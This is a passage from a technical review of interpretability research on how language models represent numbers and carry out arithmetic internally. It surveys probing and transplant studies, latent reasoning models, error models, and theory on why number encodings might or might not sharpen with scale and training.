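Kudo and colleagues counted a value as derived once a probe's accuracy passed 90%. By this standard, none of the nine models they tested on this type of problem had derived the sub-answer or the final answer before the chain began. The best early accuracy for the sub-answer ranged from 28.9% to 67.4%. For the final answer, five models had the same early accuracy of 17.8%, which suggests that their probes were just predicting the most common answer.

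Kudo and colleagues also transplanted vectors between problems, one equation and four layers at a time. In Qwen2.5-7B, transplants into the chain could change the final answer, while transplants into the problem statement had little effect. When the model copied the value of B into a later equation, it depended on the place where it had written "B = 5" rather than on the equation 2 + 3. They conclude that models calculate sub-answers as they write, and that the chain faithfully reflects the calculation.

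This conclusion is well supported for problems with a chain, but it doesn't show what a model can do without one. The chain repeats every equation, so the model doesn't need to rely on an early result even if it has one. When Qwen2.5-7B had to answer at once, it was right 77.8% of the time, and the best probe accuracy for the sub-answer was 69.1% before the answer and 79.2% in the output. No probe passed 90%, but a probe for the right value could hardly have reached 90% if the model held a wrong value in many of the problems it got wrong.

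The early readings of around 50% may come from the probe picking up the operands themselves, rather than from work towards the answer. In problems with an unneeded value, the probe read that value almost as well before the chain (43.7%) as it read the sub-answer the model needed (47.7%), which would be surprising if the readings came from that work.

### Traces of the operands

Merin tested how far such traces spread by using minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ in a single token. The test used ten copies of a word problem that differed only in the last digit of one number, so any later difference between the vectors had to come from that digit. A probe that first subtracted the average of the ten vectors could usually identify the digit from the vector at the last token of the prompt. Its average accuracy was 79–88% in three models and higher in a fourth. Guessing would give 10%.

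An ordinary probe, which sees one prompt at a time, identified the same digit only 12–27% of the time, and at most 52% of the time after training on 45,000 questions. Even a colour word in an irrelevant sentence left a trace that the minimal-pair probe detected almost perfectly. A probe's failure to find a value is therefore weak evidence that the value is absent. A probe for B may also succeed by combining traces of 2 and 3, so its success is weak evidence that the model calculated anything.

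Merin then repeated the experiment of Kudo and colleagues on Qwen2.5-7B. The probe read the sub-answer before the chain at 64%, more than in the original study. To find out what the model used, Merin transplanted vectors at the last token of B's equation, which is the second operand, and let the model write a short chain. Three transplants gave very different results:

| What Merin transplanted | Pairs in which the model wrote the other problem's B |
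|---|---|
| The whole vector | 96% |
| Only the part that carries the copied operand | 96% |
| The part that carries B, without the copied operand | 2% |

At this position, what the model needs is almost entirely the operand.

For answers without a chain, Merin designed a test that does not require isolating part of a vector. Suppose one problem is A = 4 + B with B = 2 + 1, and another is A = 5 + B with B = 1 + 1, so that both answers are 7. If the vectors after B's equation carry the value of B, then transplanting them from the second problem into the first should give 4 + 2 = 6, which is the answer to neither problem.

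Merin transplanted the vectors at all five positions between B's equation and where the model gives its answer, in every layer. The predicted answer appeared in 0.2–0.3% of pairs, compared with 88–90% when Merin transplanted the operand that differed. The model therefore doesn't seem to carry the sub-answer forward on its own. A probe could read the sub-answer 58% of the time at the last token of the prompt, but replacing the whole vector there did not change the answer.

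Another version used pairs with different answers, so it could also detect a finished answer or a mixture of values. The model's answer changed to the other problem's answer in about 8% of pairs, between Merin's thresholds for a positive and a negative result. Most of this effect came from the equals sign just before the answer.

The answer seems to form late in this model, since the operands' own positions stop mattering after layer 23 of 28. That would fit either two quick steps at the end or a memorised table of answers for the three digits. These results come from a single independent researcher's preprint and cover only one model and single-digit problems, so they don't rule out hidden sub-answers in general, but they do show why the probe readings could not establish them.

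Probe results are also ambiguous in problems such as a + b − c. The intermediate value a + b equals the final answer plus c, so a probe that seems to read a + b may instead be reading the answer and a copy of c. Merin found a weak signal for a + b in Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its layers up to four times, but could not distinguish between these two possibilities. Replacing the signal changed the model's output digit in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random replacement.

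### Setting up a problem and calculating it

A model that gives a wrong answer at once may have misunderstood the problem or miscalculated. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, separated these skills. If someone earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, setting up the problem means writing 12 × (50/60), and calculating it means finding 10. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on each skill and on both together. On average, a chain of thought raised accuracy in the four larger models by:

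| Task | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Solving the word problem | 62.8 |
| Calculating a given expression | 58.7 |
| Writing the expression with numbers | 17.6 |
| Writing the expression with letters | 6.7 |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from calculation. The problems in the main test take two to eight steps, so this is expected if models find it hard to pass values from one hidden step to the next. However, the comparison somewhat favours setting up, because a model can build an expression piece by piece over several tokens, but without a chain it has to complete the whole calculation before it writes the first token of the answer.

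Cheng and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B, the operation reaches the last position at about layers 13 and 14, the operands arrive at layers 15 and 16, and the calculation begins at layer 18. To check this order, they transplanted vectors from a problem that required 5 + 3 into one that required 11 − 7. At layers 13 and 14, the transplant made 18 more likely, because it transferred the addition but left the original operands, 11 and 7. From layer 15 onwards, it made 8 more likely, because it also transferred the operands 5 and 3.

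The operation even transferred from problems written with letters. A vector from a problem about x − y could make the model answer 2 instead of 8 to a problem about 5 + 3. One hidden stage can feed another here, but it passes on an instruction to subtract, which cannot be approximate as a number can. The layers agree well with those that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B, where layer 18 forms the hidden sum. If a model needs that many layers to set up and complete its first operation, only the remaining layers are available for steps that depend on the result.

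### Models that reason in vectors

Some researchers train models to take extra steps by feeding the final vector back in as the next input instead of turning it into a token. This vector need not match an exact number, so a rough value could pass from step to step.

One exploratory study examined a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model trained with CODI, a method that teaches a model to compress written chains of thought into a few of these latent vectors. The problems needed three steps. For example, if a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5, and each member then recruits 2 more, the steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. When the researchers compared each latent vector with the model's output vectors, the third vector gave high probability to the first intermediate value and the fifth to the second, even for many problems that the model got wrong.

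The researchers then replaced these two vectors with averages taken from other prompts. Accuracy stayed the same if the other prompts had the same intermediate values and fell notably if they had different ones. Replacing the fifth vector also changed some answers to the value implied by the new intermediate result. This did not happen often, but it happened far more often than with a random vector. The intermediate values therefore seem to influence the answer. However, the first test used only ten combinations of numbers, so prompts with the same intermediate values probably often had the same operands too, and copies of the operands could explain part of the effect.

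This model also solved many of the problems without the latent vectors. On GSM8K, a standard set of word problems, it scored 36.7% when it answered directly and 41.6% with the vectors. The gain was larger on a simpler set, where the score rose from 67.8% to 83.3%.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, compared CODI with control models, all built on GPT-2 small. One control had learned filler tokens in place of vectors that the model feeds back. Correct intermediate values were readable from this control more often than from CODI, so reading them does not show that the feedback produces them. Removing the latent steps had mixed effects on word problems:

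| Model | With latent steps | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| CODI | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Coconut, another latent method | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut with a changed training schedule | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| Control with filler tokens | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Aswal and colleagues argue that latent steps influence answers to varying degrees, so calling them simply used or unused is too crude. The control gives more reason to doubt the exploratory study's readings than its replacements, which did change the model's answers.

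*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) measures the timing more precisely for one sequential task. It paired prompts that had the same final input but different intermediate states, then swapped their vectors at one position at a time. The answer changed to the other prompt's answer in 90.1% of cases when the swap was made at the token that opens the latent steps, 71.5% at the second latent step and 0.5% at the fifth. The information that determines the answer is therefore active early. However, the swaps replaced the whole vector, which may also have carried traces of the earlier inputs. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that CODI models rely on compression and shortcut-like paths on longer chains.

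### Near misses modulo 57

In an informal test, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, made errors that look like rough intermediate values. It had to calculate each number from 970 to 1025 modulo 57 and reply with only the result. Its most likely answer was usually within 3 of the correct one, and it did much better at the lower end of the range. Some answers were impossible. For example, 1025 modulo 57 is 56, the largest possible remainder, but the model assigned a probability of 53% to the answer 59 and 46% to 58. GPT-4o made similar errors.

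To find a remainder, one can calculate

r = N − 57q

where q is the quotient rounded down. For every number in this test, q is 17 and the multiple to subtract is 969. A rough quotient would explain the pattern, provided the model doesn't round it to a whole number before using it. A quotient that is too low by 0.05 makes the remainder too high by about 3. A whole-number quotient that is off by one would instead shift the answer by 57. Gemma-2-2B seems to have made an error of that second kind when it gave 8 as its most likely answer to 15 modulo 7, as if it had subtracted 7 once instead of twice.

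An inexact product would have the same effect as a rough quotient. GPT-4.1 favoured 52 over the correct 49 for 1018 and gave 59 for 1025. Subtracting 966 instead of 969 produces both answers. But a single wrong product would cause the same error across the range, which doesn't fit the better results on lower numbers.

The errors also fit the rule that division doesn't preserve remainders. If the model had the exact quotient, 17, it could compute that 57 × 17 ends in 9 and that the remainder of 1025 must therefore end in 6. But the last digit of 1025 doesn't determine the quotient, so an exact last-digit path lacks an input it needs. No circuit study has confirmed any of this, and the model could equally be interpolating between remembered examples without computing a quotient.

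### Do rough intermediate values cause wrong answers?

Hidden intermediate values can causally affect final answers. The evidence is strongest for the hidden sum in Llama 3.1 8B, because transplanting that sum from a plain addition into a calendar question makes the model answer with the month the sum implies. But nearly all the interventions swap one value for another to test how often the answer changes to match. They don't vary the value's precision, so they can't show that an imprecise value led to a wrong answer. The errors on calendar questions suggest a faulty conversion from sum to month more than an imprecise sum.

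A direct test would change only the rough size of an intermediate value. For (36 + 59) × 7, one could vary the size signal from 92 to 95 and keep the last-digit signal fixed. If the model restores the exact sum before multiplying, the answer should stay at 665. If it multiplies the rough value first and corrects the last digit afterwards, the answer should be 645 at 92, 655 at 93 or 94, and 665 at 95.

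A simpler test, which needs no access to the vectors, would be to compare the errors on (36 + 59) × 3 and (36 + 59) × 7 with those on 95 × 3 and 95 × 7. If rough sums pass into the multiplication, the problems that include the addition should have extra errors that grow in proportion to the multiplier, and most of the wrong answers should still have the right last digit.

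## Whether number encodings become more precise with scale

Larger models usually make fewer arithmetic mistakes than smaller ones. The scale claim puts this down to their number encodings, but it combines two different ideas, and a third explanation leaves the encodings unchanged. Each would need its own measurement, made on models of several sizes from the same family:

- Larger models may have finer encodings, in which neighbouring numbers lie further apart relative to the noise. To test this, one would record the vector for 47 in many different texts, measure how widely those vectors scatter, and compare the scatter with the distance to the vectors for 48.
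- Larger models may have more redundant encodings. One would then add noise to the number vectors, or remove encodings in combination, and check whether larger models tolerate more damage before their answers change.
- Larger models may make better use of encodings that are no better than a small model's. In that case, models with equal scatter and equal tolerance would still differ in how often they answer correctly.

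Most of the available comparisons are less direct than this.

### Arithmetic errors and readable embeddings

Kadlčík and colleagues measured how well a sine-wave probe could identify numbers from a model's embeddings and how often the model got sums and differences wrong. They used operands below 500 for sums and below 1,000 for differences, so every answer was a single token. The last column of the table, calculated from two of their figures, gives the share of all sums in which the model was wrong but the probe had identified both operands correctly.

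| Model | Subtraction errors | Addition errors | Addition errors with both operands readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 28.08% | 22.21% | 13.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.36% | 1.12% | 0.88% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.17% | 0.21% | 0.12% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.37% | 0.05% | not reported |
| Llama 3 1B | 1.42% | 2.58% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.15% | 0.45% | 0.44% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.01% | 0.24% | 0.22% |

Larger models make far fewer errors, even though Kadlčík and colleagues chose the prompt that worked best for the smallest models. But the probe's accuracy can hardly show whether the embeddings also become more precise, because it is already close to its ceiling. In the smallest Llama model, the probe misread only four of the 1,000 embeddings, so an encoding twice as precise would get almost the same score.

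The more informative last column shows that addition errors with readable operands fell about a hundredfold from OLMo 2 1B to 13B and about elevenfold from Llama 3 1B to 8B. Most of the improvement therefore did not come from unreadable embeddings becoming readable. It could still have come from more precise encodings or from better calculation, which would produce the same figures. Encodings could have become more precise because a probe can identify a number correctly by a wide or a narrow margin, and later layers may encode numbers better in the larger models.

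Poor embeddings seem to cause some mistakes. Of the four numbers misread in Llama 3 1B, only the number 4 could be an operand in the addition test. By a rough count, it occurs in 0.4% of the sums but accounts for 4.6% of the errors. In subtraction, the misread numbers are not overrepresented among the errors, occurring in about 0.6% of the problems and 0.4% of the errors.

There is less evidence about whether redundancy increases with scale. Štefánik and colleagues found the same 63 leading frequencies in the embeddings of all eight models they compared, whatever the size. If larger models held more periodic encodings, their embeddings might contain additional strong frequencies. However, this result doesn't show how many copies of each wave later layers hold. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues' digit-swapping experiments succeeded less often in Llama 3 70B than in Llama 3 8B, but that doesn't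 settle the question either.

### The exception of OLMo 2 32B

OLMo 2 32B made the fewest addition errors in its family, but its number embeddings barely show the wave pattern found in the other models. The sine-wave probe did poorly on them, and the pattern also looked weak in a plot of their principal components and in a Fourier transform. Size alone can't be the cause, because Kadlčík and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion parameters and found such a weak pattern only in OLMo 2 32B.

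The model may build the waves after the embedding layer. Its first layers can turn embeddings into whatever form the calculation needs, as long as each embedding is distinct. Alternatively, the model might calculate with a different kind of encoding. Applying the probe to the middle layers could distinguish between these explanations, but Štefánik and colleagues left out models above 30 billion parameters because of hardware limits.

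Models don't need clean waves in their embeddings to add accurately. This weakens the case for judging a large model's number encoding by its embeddings. Even if embedding quality did change with scale, arithmetic accuracy would not have to follow the same trend.

### Line breaks depend on more than size

Size also explains little of how well open models from different families place line breaks in fixed-width text, the task for which Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters. T-Tech found that the GPT-2 models, from smallest to largest, placed only 12.3–19.7% of the breaks correctly. Pythia-410m, about a quarter the size of the largest GPT-2 model, placed 63.8% correctly. T-Tech attributes the difference mainly to training data and exposure to formatted text.

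Within a model family, accuracy increased with size only up to a point. In the Pythia models, it rose from 36.1% at 160 million parameters to 63.8% at 410 million, but reached only 66.4% in the largest Pythia model tested. Qwen3 improved similarly, from 39.0% at 0.6 billion parameters to between 60.7% and 67.8% in models with 1.7 billion or more.

T-Tech also probed the 160-million and 410-million-parameter Pythia models for the character count. The best R² was 0.744 in the smaller model and 0.724 in the larger one. The count was therefore slightly harder to read from the larger model, even though that model placed nearly twice as many breaks correctly. Similarly, the R² for Gemma-3-4B was only 0.491, but every Gemma 3 model placed at least 63.9% of the breaks correctly.

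These comparisons suggest that larger models use their number encodings better, rather than encoding numbers more finely. But a linear probe scores an encoding by how well it fits a straight line, so a finer encoding could score lower if the model separates neighbouring counts by placing them along a curve.

### How much noise a wider model should have

Superposition is a theoretical reason to expect more precise number encodings in larger models. A wider residual stream has more room for different directions, so they should interfere less with each other.

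Take two random directions of length one, u and v, in a space of m dimensions. The squares of v's components along m perpendicular axes add up to 1. Since v is equally likely to point anywhere, each square averages 1/m, including the one along u. The typical overlap is therefore

|u·v| ≈ 1/√m

or about 0.016 for a width of 4,096. Suppose a model reads a number along u while K unrelated features, each of strength α, are active. Their overlaps have random signs and partly cancel, which leaves a typical noise of

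σ ≈ α√(K/m)

Choosing the directions carefully doesn't improve this rate. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a known result that among ν directions of length one, with ν at least m, some pair must overlap by at least

√((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)))

For 50,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.0150, hardly less than the typical overlap of random directions.

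Liu and colleagues trained small networks to compress many features into m dimensions and then recover them. When a network kept all the features and let them overlap, its loss, a squared error that follows the square of the overlap, fell roughly as 1/m across a wide range of feature frequencies. They also examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps between the models' output vectors for tokens also fell roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04.

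If the same rule holds for number encodings, the typical error in a number is proportional to 1/√m, where m is the model's width, so halving the error takes four times the width. Liu and colleagues estimate that the number of parameters in DeepMind's Chinchilla models grows as about m^2.5, so four times the width means about 33 times as many parameters.

Even such slow progress can greatly reduce wrong answers when a model combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit. The answer is wrong only if the estimate misses by more than 5:

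| Relative width | Typical error of the estimate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 9.6% |
| 2 | 2.1 | 1.8% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.09% |

Errors can therefore fall steeply even if resolution improves only modestly. But the rule doesn't match the arithmetic results well. As a rough check, if every wrong sum results from normally distributed noise crossing a fixed threshold, OLMo 2's addition error rate should fall from 22% at 1 billion parameters to about 4% at 13 billion, but it fell to 0.21%. Llama 3's should fall from 2.6% at 1 billion parameters to less than 0.1% at 8 billion, but it fell only to 0.24%. The rule predicts too little improvement for OLMo 2 and too much for Llama 3, so other differences between the models must matter.

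The prediction depends on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that K stays fixed, but a wider model may use its extra dimensions to represent more features at once. If K grows in proportion to m, the noise stays the same. The second is that the directions for numbers are random, but a model could keep them nearly perpendicular to other active features. A line and four circles take up only nine dimensions, so even a small model could do this, and interference would then limit its arithmetic very little.

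Liu and colleagues measured the output vectors of whole vocabularies rather than number encodings, so their data don't show whether either assumption is true. They also point out that developers seem to have increased depth more than width between about 70 and 700 billion parameters. In that range, interference should decrease less with size, although extra layers could still help a model calculate.

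### Small errors that cross a threshold

Noise also affects long tasks, in which many small errors can add up. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A model of errors in transformers*, derive a formula for how accuracy falls as such a task gets longer. Let c be the length of the task, such as the number of digits in each operand. The formula follows from these assumptions:

- The model behaves like a perfect one whose parameters are slightly wrong. The difference between the two models' output vectors is an error vector.
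- The largest error vector during a task has q independent components, each normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of σc. Its size is proportional to c because small errors in attention accumulate in the same direction.
- The model writes a wrong token if the length of this vector exceeds a threshold τ.

The accuracy a is the chance that the error vector stays within the threshold:

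a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2), where r = qσ²/τ²

Here Γ is the gamma function and γ is the lower incomplete gamma function, which integrates the same expression only up to its second argument. The formula has just two adjustable parameters: r measures the noise relative to the threshold, and q is roughly the number of directions in which the output can go wrong. For q = 2 it simplifies to

a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

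With r = 0.0004, accuracy is 98% at a length of 25, 63% at 50 and 22% at 100. The errors are present from the start but have almost no effect until they approach the threshold.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro and on DeepSeek R1, with eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts. An easier quantity to compare than r is the length 1/√r, at which accuracy has dropped to between 50% and 70% if q is at least 1. For four of the tasks, their fitted values give:

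| Task | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list | 61 | 66 | 141 |
| First moves of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle | 62 | 34 | 115 |
| Adding binary numbers | 11 | 15 | 14 |
| Multiplying by 7,869 | 7 | 8 | 11 |

The curves fitted most of the data well. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest r on only five of the eight tasks, although Raju and Netrapalli describe it as markedly better on all of them. DeepSeek R1 had a lower r on binary addition and on addition with a prescribed algorithm, and Flash had a slightly lower r on a problem about choosing non-adjacent numbers from a list.

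The interpretation of q as a number of directions is less certain than the fit, because q ranges from 0.24 to 13.9 and a number of directions can't be less than one. The data also fit about equally well if the error grows with √c instead of c, but this changes q considerably. For Flash, on a task that repeatedly multiplies and adds, q rises from 13.9 to 53. Raju and Netrapalli chose growth with c partly because it gives smaller values of q, which are easier to interpret.

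The formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on plain addition at all, because the accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model uses different methods for different lengths. When they prescribed a digit-by-digit procedure, its accuracy fit the formula, which supports their suspicion, although the fitted q was only 0.56.

A lower r isn't evidence that a model encodes numbers more precisely. All three models could write out their reasoning, so they didn't have to hold the whole calculation in their vectors, and Raju and Netrapalli attribute the noise to attention to irrelevant tokens. The prompt can also change r in the same model. When the researchers told Flash to treat the digits as coefficients of a polynomial, which labels each digit with its place, r for multiplication fell from 0.022 to 0.0038. The corresponding length rose from 7 to 16 digits,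 and Flash became more accurate than Pro was with the ordinary prompt.

The threshold does carry over to number encodings. A small improvement in an encoding can turn many wrong answers into right ones if noise is just above the threshold, but even a large improvement leaves accuracy unchanged if noise is already far below it. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much an encoding has changed.

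### Better answers without written steps

Large models can appear to have a more precise sense of number than small ones when both answer immediately. Yuchi and colleagues also gave their mixed-notation comparisons to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which were right 94% and 92% of the time, compared with 50–70% for the seven smaller open models. GPT-4.1 also made errors more often when the numbers were close, as one would expect if it encoded their magnitudes noisily.

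But a linear classifier could already identify the larger number from the small models' vectors, so their encodings weren't what limited their accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 50.0% to 95.7%, slightly above GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning.

Models of similar size also differ in how well they use the numerical information they encode. The classifier did almost equally well on Llama-2-7B (98.4%) and Qwen3-8B (98.9%), but Llama-2-7B answered 51% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-8B 70%. Yuchi and colleagues could not examine GPT-4.1's vectors, so its advantage could come from more precise encodings, better use of them, or both.

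Yuchi and colleagues did find one link between encodings and answers. Among the seven open models, those with more readable numbers in the first three layers tended to answer better, although readability was still low in those layers. They suggest that early information is more useful because later layers can still work with it. A larger model might therefore reach the same resolution as a smaller one but with more of its layers left for the calculation, a difference that a single score for each model would not show.

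The same model can also improve when it has more token positions at which to process a problem before answering. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reported in December 2025 that several recent models solve more mathematics problems without written steps if the prompt repeats the problem or adds irrelevant filler tokens. The added tokens provide more positions but don't change the model's weights, so the embedding of every number stays the same. If newer or larger models benefit more from these positions, their scores can rise even if they encode numbers no more precisely.

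### Low-bit arithmetic and model size

Size can also interact with the number of bits that store each entry of a vector. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* gives a theoretical account of when a larger model can make up for having fewer bits. It considers transformers with a fixed number of layers that have to write the answer directly, and compares two settings. At low precision, each entry has the same small number of bits however long the input is. At standard precision, the number of bits can grow with the logarithm of the input length. The width a model needs is then:

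| Task | Low precision | Standard precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers of n digits | at most proportional to n² | fixed |
| Adding many numbers | more than any power of the input size | fixed |
| Multiplying two numbers of n digits | more than any power of the input size | at most proportional to n² |

A wider low-precision model can handle longer additions of two numbers, but for adding many numbers or multiplying, the required width soon becomes impractical. The tasks differ in how large the totals within the calculation can get. When a model adds two numbers, the digits in one column and the carry never total more than 19. When it adds 20 numbers, the digits in one column alone can total 180, but a four-bit entry has only 16 possible values. The model then has to spread the total over many entries, and combining them correctly is hard. The proof shows that a network able to add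 many numbers, or to multiply, could also decide whether most of a long string of bits are ones. Networks of this kind can't do that with a fixed depth unless they become enormous.

The experiments fit this pattern. At low precision, both small transformers trained from scratch and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct added two numbers adequately but lost much more accuracy when adding many numbers or multiplying. Running a large model with fewer bits can therefore weaken its arithmetic even if its number encodings were initially good.

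The theorems concern calculation rather than how precisely a model encodes numbers. They describe how the required width grows as inputs get ever longer, so they don't predict the length at which a particular model will fail. A model that can write out intermediate steps is not subject to the same limits.

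## What training rewards, and what it leaves imprecise

The training claim is that models develop number encodings because these improve the prediction of text. Establishing this requires more than finding the encodings in a trained model. It also requires a reason why training would favour several precise encodings over one rough one, and evidence that this reason applies in real training.

### The argument from margins

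If the correct token has only one serious rival, the training loss for that token, −ln p, depends on the margin m:

loss = ln(1 + exp(−m))

The loss never reaches zero, so a wider margin lowers it even when the model already gets every answer right. It is 0.13 at a margin of 2, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. Adding encodings with different frequencies widens the margin. In the idealised vote modulo 113, the margin is 0.0015 with one frequency and 2.41 with five. Training should therefore keep adding frequencies beyond those the model needs to answer correctly.

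However, the incentive to widen the margin shrinks quickly as the margin grows. A small increase at a margin of 10 lowers the loss about 2,600 times less than the same increase at 2. The argument also assumes that the context determines the next token. If a particular number follows a phrase only 90% of the time, the loss is lowest when the model gives that number a probability of 90%. With only one alternative token, this corresponds to a margin of 2.2, and widening the margin further increases the loss.

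The theory of margin maximisation turns the argument into a precise question of which network has the largest margin among all those whose weights have a given total size. According to He and colleagues, Morwani and colleagues (2023) analysed modular addition this way, but with a non-standard measure of weight size. He and colleagues examined how frequencies emerge during ordinary training.

One paper found that frequencies compete within each neuron. A neuron starts with random weights, which contain a little of every frequency. The frequency that starts strongest, with its input and output phases best aligned, grows exponentially faster than the others until it dominates the neuron. The paper calls this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates.

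This gives a different reason for the variety of frequencies in the 512-neuron network, which learned all 11. If each neuron settles on a frequency independently, with all 11 equally likely, the chance that the network misses any of them is less than one in a billion billion. A network of 20 neurons would miss one or two on average. A wide network can therefore end up with every frequency, and dozens of neurons for each, even if training doesn't reward having them all.

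Both lines of theory concern networks trained under conditions that don't hold for a language model. The networks are small and learn a single task, so nothing else uses their capacity, and every sum in the training data occurs equally often and has one right answer.

### The argument from rough use

The opposing argument is that most text requires only a rough idea of a number. A reader can follow a sentence about a town of 48,317 people without remembering the last digit. A language model also has to represent everything else in the text, so redundant number encodings take up space and weights that it could use for something more common.

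The loss doesn't favour rough values, because a near miss reduces it no more than a distant one. If the correct token is 95, the loss depends only on the probability assigned to 95, not on whether the rest goes to 94 or to 12. Knowing a number's rough size helps only by ruling out candidates. With 1,000 equally likely candidates, the loss is ln 1,000, or 6.9. An estimate that leaves ten of them reduces it to 2.3, and the exact value reduces it to zero. When the context determines the number, as in a sum or a repeated price, the last digit therefore accounts for a third of the possible reduction in loss. A more precise encoding of earlier numbers may not help at all if the context leaves the next number open.

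Lack of room is a weak argument against a single set of encodings, since a line and four circles take up only nine dimensions. Whether spare copies use too many weights depends on how the training method penalises those weights.

### What weight decay does to copies

Weight decay is a common training technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. It acts roughly like a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a signal passes through L weights in a row, so that its strength is

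c = w₁ × w₂ × … × w(L)

For a given strength, the sum of squares is smallest when all the weights are the same size, c^(1/L). The cost is then

cost of one path = L · c^(2/L)

If the network splits the signal into k equal copies, each needs a strength of only c/k. Together they cost

k · L · (c/k)^(2/L) = k^(1 − 2/L) × cost of one path

The effect depends on the number of layers:

| Weight layers in the path | Cost factor for k copies | Factor for four copies |
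|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/k | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | k^(1/3) | 1.59 |
| 4 | k^(1/2) | 2 |

Weight decay rewards copies in a single layer, is neutral about them in two layers and penalises them in deeper paths.

The derivation assumes that the copies share no weights, that every weight decays equally and that training balances the weights along each path. It also assumes an activation function that allows scale to be shifted freely between layers. ReLU allows this, because doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Normalisation breaks the link between a weight's size and its effect, and some optimisers apply weight decay in a way that isn't equivalent to a penalty on squared weights.

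Activation functions can make a path count as longer than its number of weight layers. A neuron that squares its input uses its input weights twice, so L is 3 for a network with two layers of weights. The ℓ₂,₃ norm, used in Morwani and colleagues' analysis, adds up the cubes of the neurons' weight sizes. For neurons that square their input, splitting one into k copies doesn't change the total. The norm therefore can't explain why a network would end up with one number of copies rather than another, whereas ordinary weight decay would favour fewer.

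The same reasoning applies to different frequencies, except that these also widen the margin. With a fixed budget of squared weights divided equally among m frequencies, the strength of each is proportional to m^(−L/2). Multiplying this by the margins from the idealised vote modulo 113 gives the following, on a scale where one frequency alone has a strength of 1:

| Frequencies | Margin for L = 2 | Margin for L = 3 | Margin for L = 4 |
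|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| 14, 35, 41 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| The trained network's five | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| All 56 | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

With two layers, using every frequency gives the widest margin for the budget. With three or four, the trained network's five frequencies give a wider margin than all 56. This may explain why McCracken and colleagues' networks used far fewer frequencies once they had a learned embedding or another layer. The explanation assumes that their training favoured small weights, and the calculation ignores most details of a real network. Still, it suggests that training rewards using more frequencies only up to a point, then penalises adding more.

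Neurons with the same frequency can share one embedding, so adding another neuron only requires copying weights in the two layers after it. For ReLU neurons, these copies need not increase the weight-decay penalty. A new frequency also needs its own directions in the embedding, so weight decay would penalize adding frequencies more than adding neurons to an existing one.

Weight decay also prunes within individual neurons. He et al. studied grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later gets new ones right. In their account, the network memorises with neurons that still contain a mixture of frequencies. Weight decay then removes the extra frequencies in two further stages, until each neuron has only one. This is evidence that weight decay removes noise, but not that it removes spare copies.

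Noise and dropout push the other way. Averaging copies reduces any noise that they don't share. Dropout switches off each unit with some probability q and scales up the rest to compensate. The total strength of k copies then varies by

c · √(q / ((1 − q)k))

With q = 0.1, this is 33% of the signal for one copy and 17% for four, while the chance of losing every copy falls from 10% to 0.01%. Dropout therefore rewards copies even when weight decay penalises them. This supports Teplica's suggestion about dropout, but some language models are trained without it. Interference still adds noise in those models, but copying a signal helps less if the copies share their errors.

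### Waves from the statistics of text

Periodic patterns could also arise without any reward for exact arithmetic. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive them from how often words appear near each other. They start with simple word embedding models, which learn only from pairs of words. For words i and j, the relevant statistic is approximately

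M(i, j) ≈ ln( P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) )

where P(i, j) is the probability that the two words occur close together. M is positive if they do so more often than chance. An embedding model learns the strongest patterns in the table of these values.

Suppose M depends only on the distance between two words on some scale, so that January and March are related in the same way as June and August. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry and prove that the strongest patterns are then sine waves. If M also falls off exponentially with distance, which fits the data for months and years, then for a scale that wraps around, the wave that completes n cycles has the amplitude

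a(n) = √(2σ / (1 + π²n²σ²))

Here σ is the distance over which the association fades, on a scale of length 2. The predicted curves match those in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in large language models.

The amplitude shrinks as the waves get shorter. If the numbers from 0 to 999 followed this formula with σ = 1, a wave of period 10 would have only about 1% of the amplitude of the longest wave. The text statistics would therefore produce an encoding that represents a number's rough size strongly and its exact value only faintly. Consistent with this, Karkada and colleagues found that a linear probe for historical years became more precise with each shorter wave it could use, until it began to overfit.

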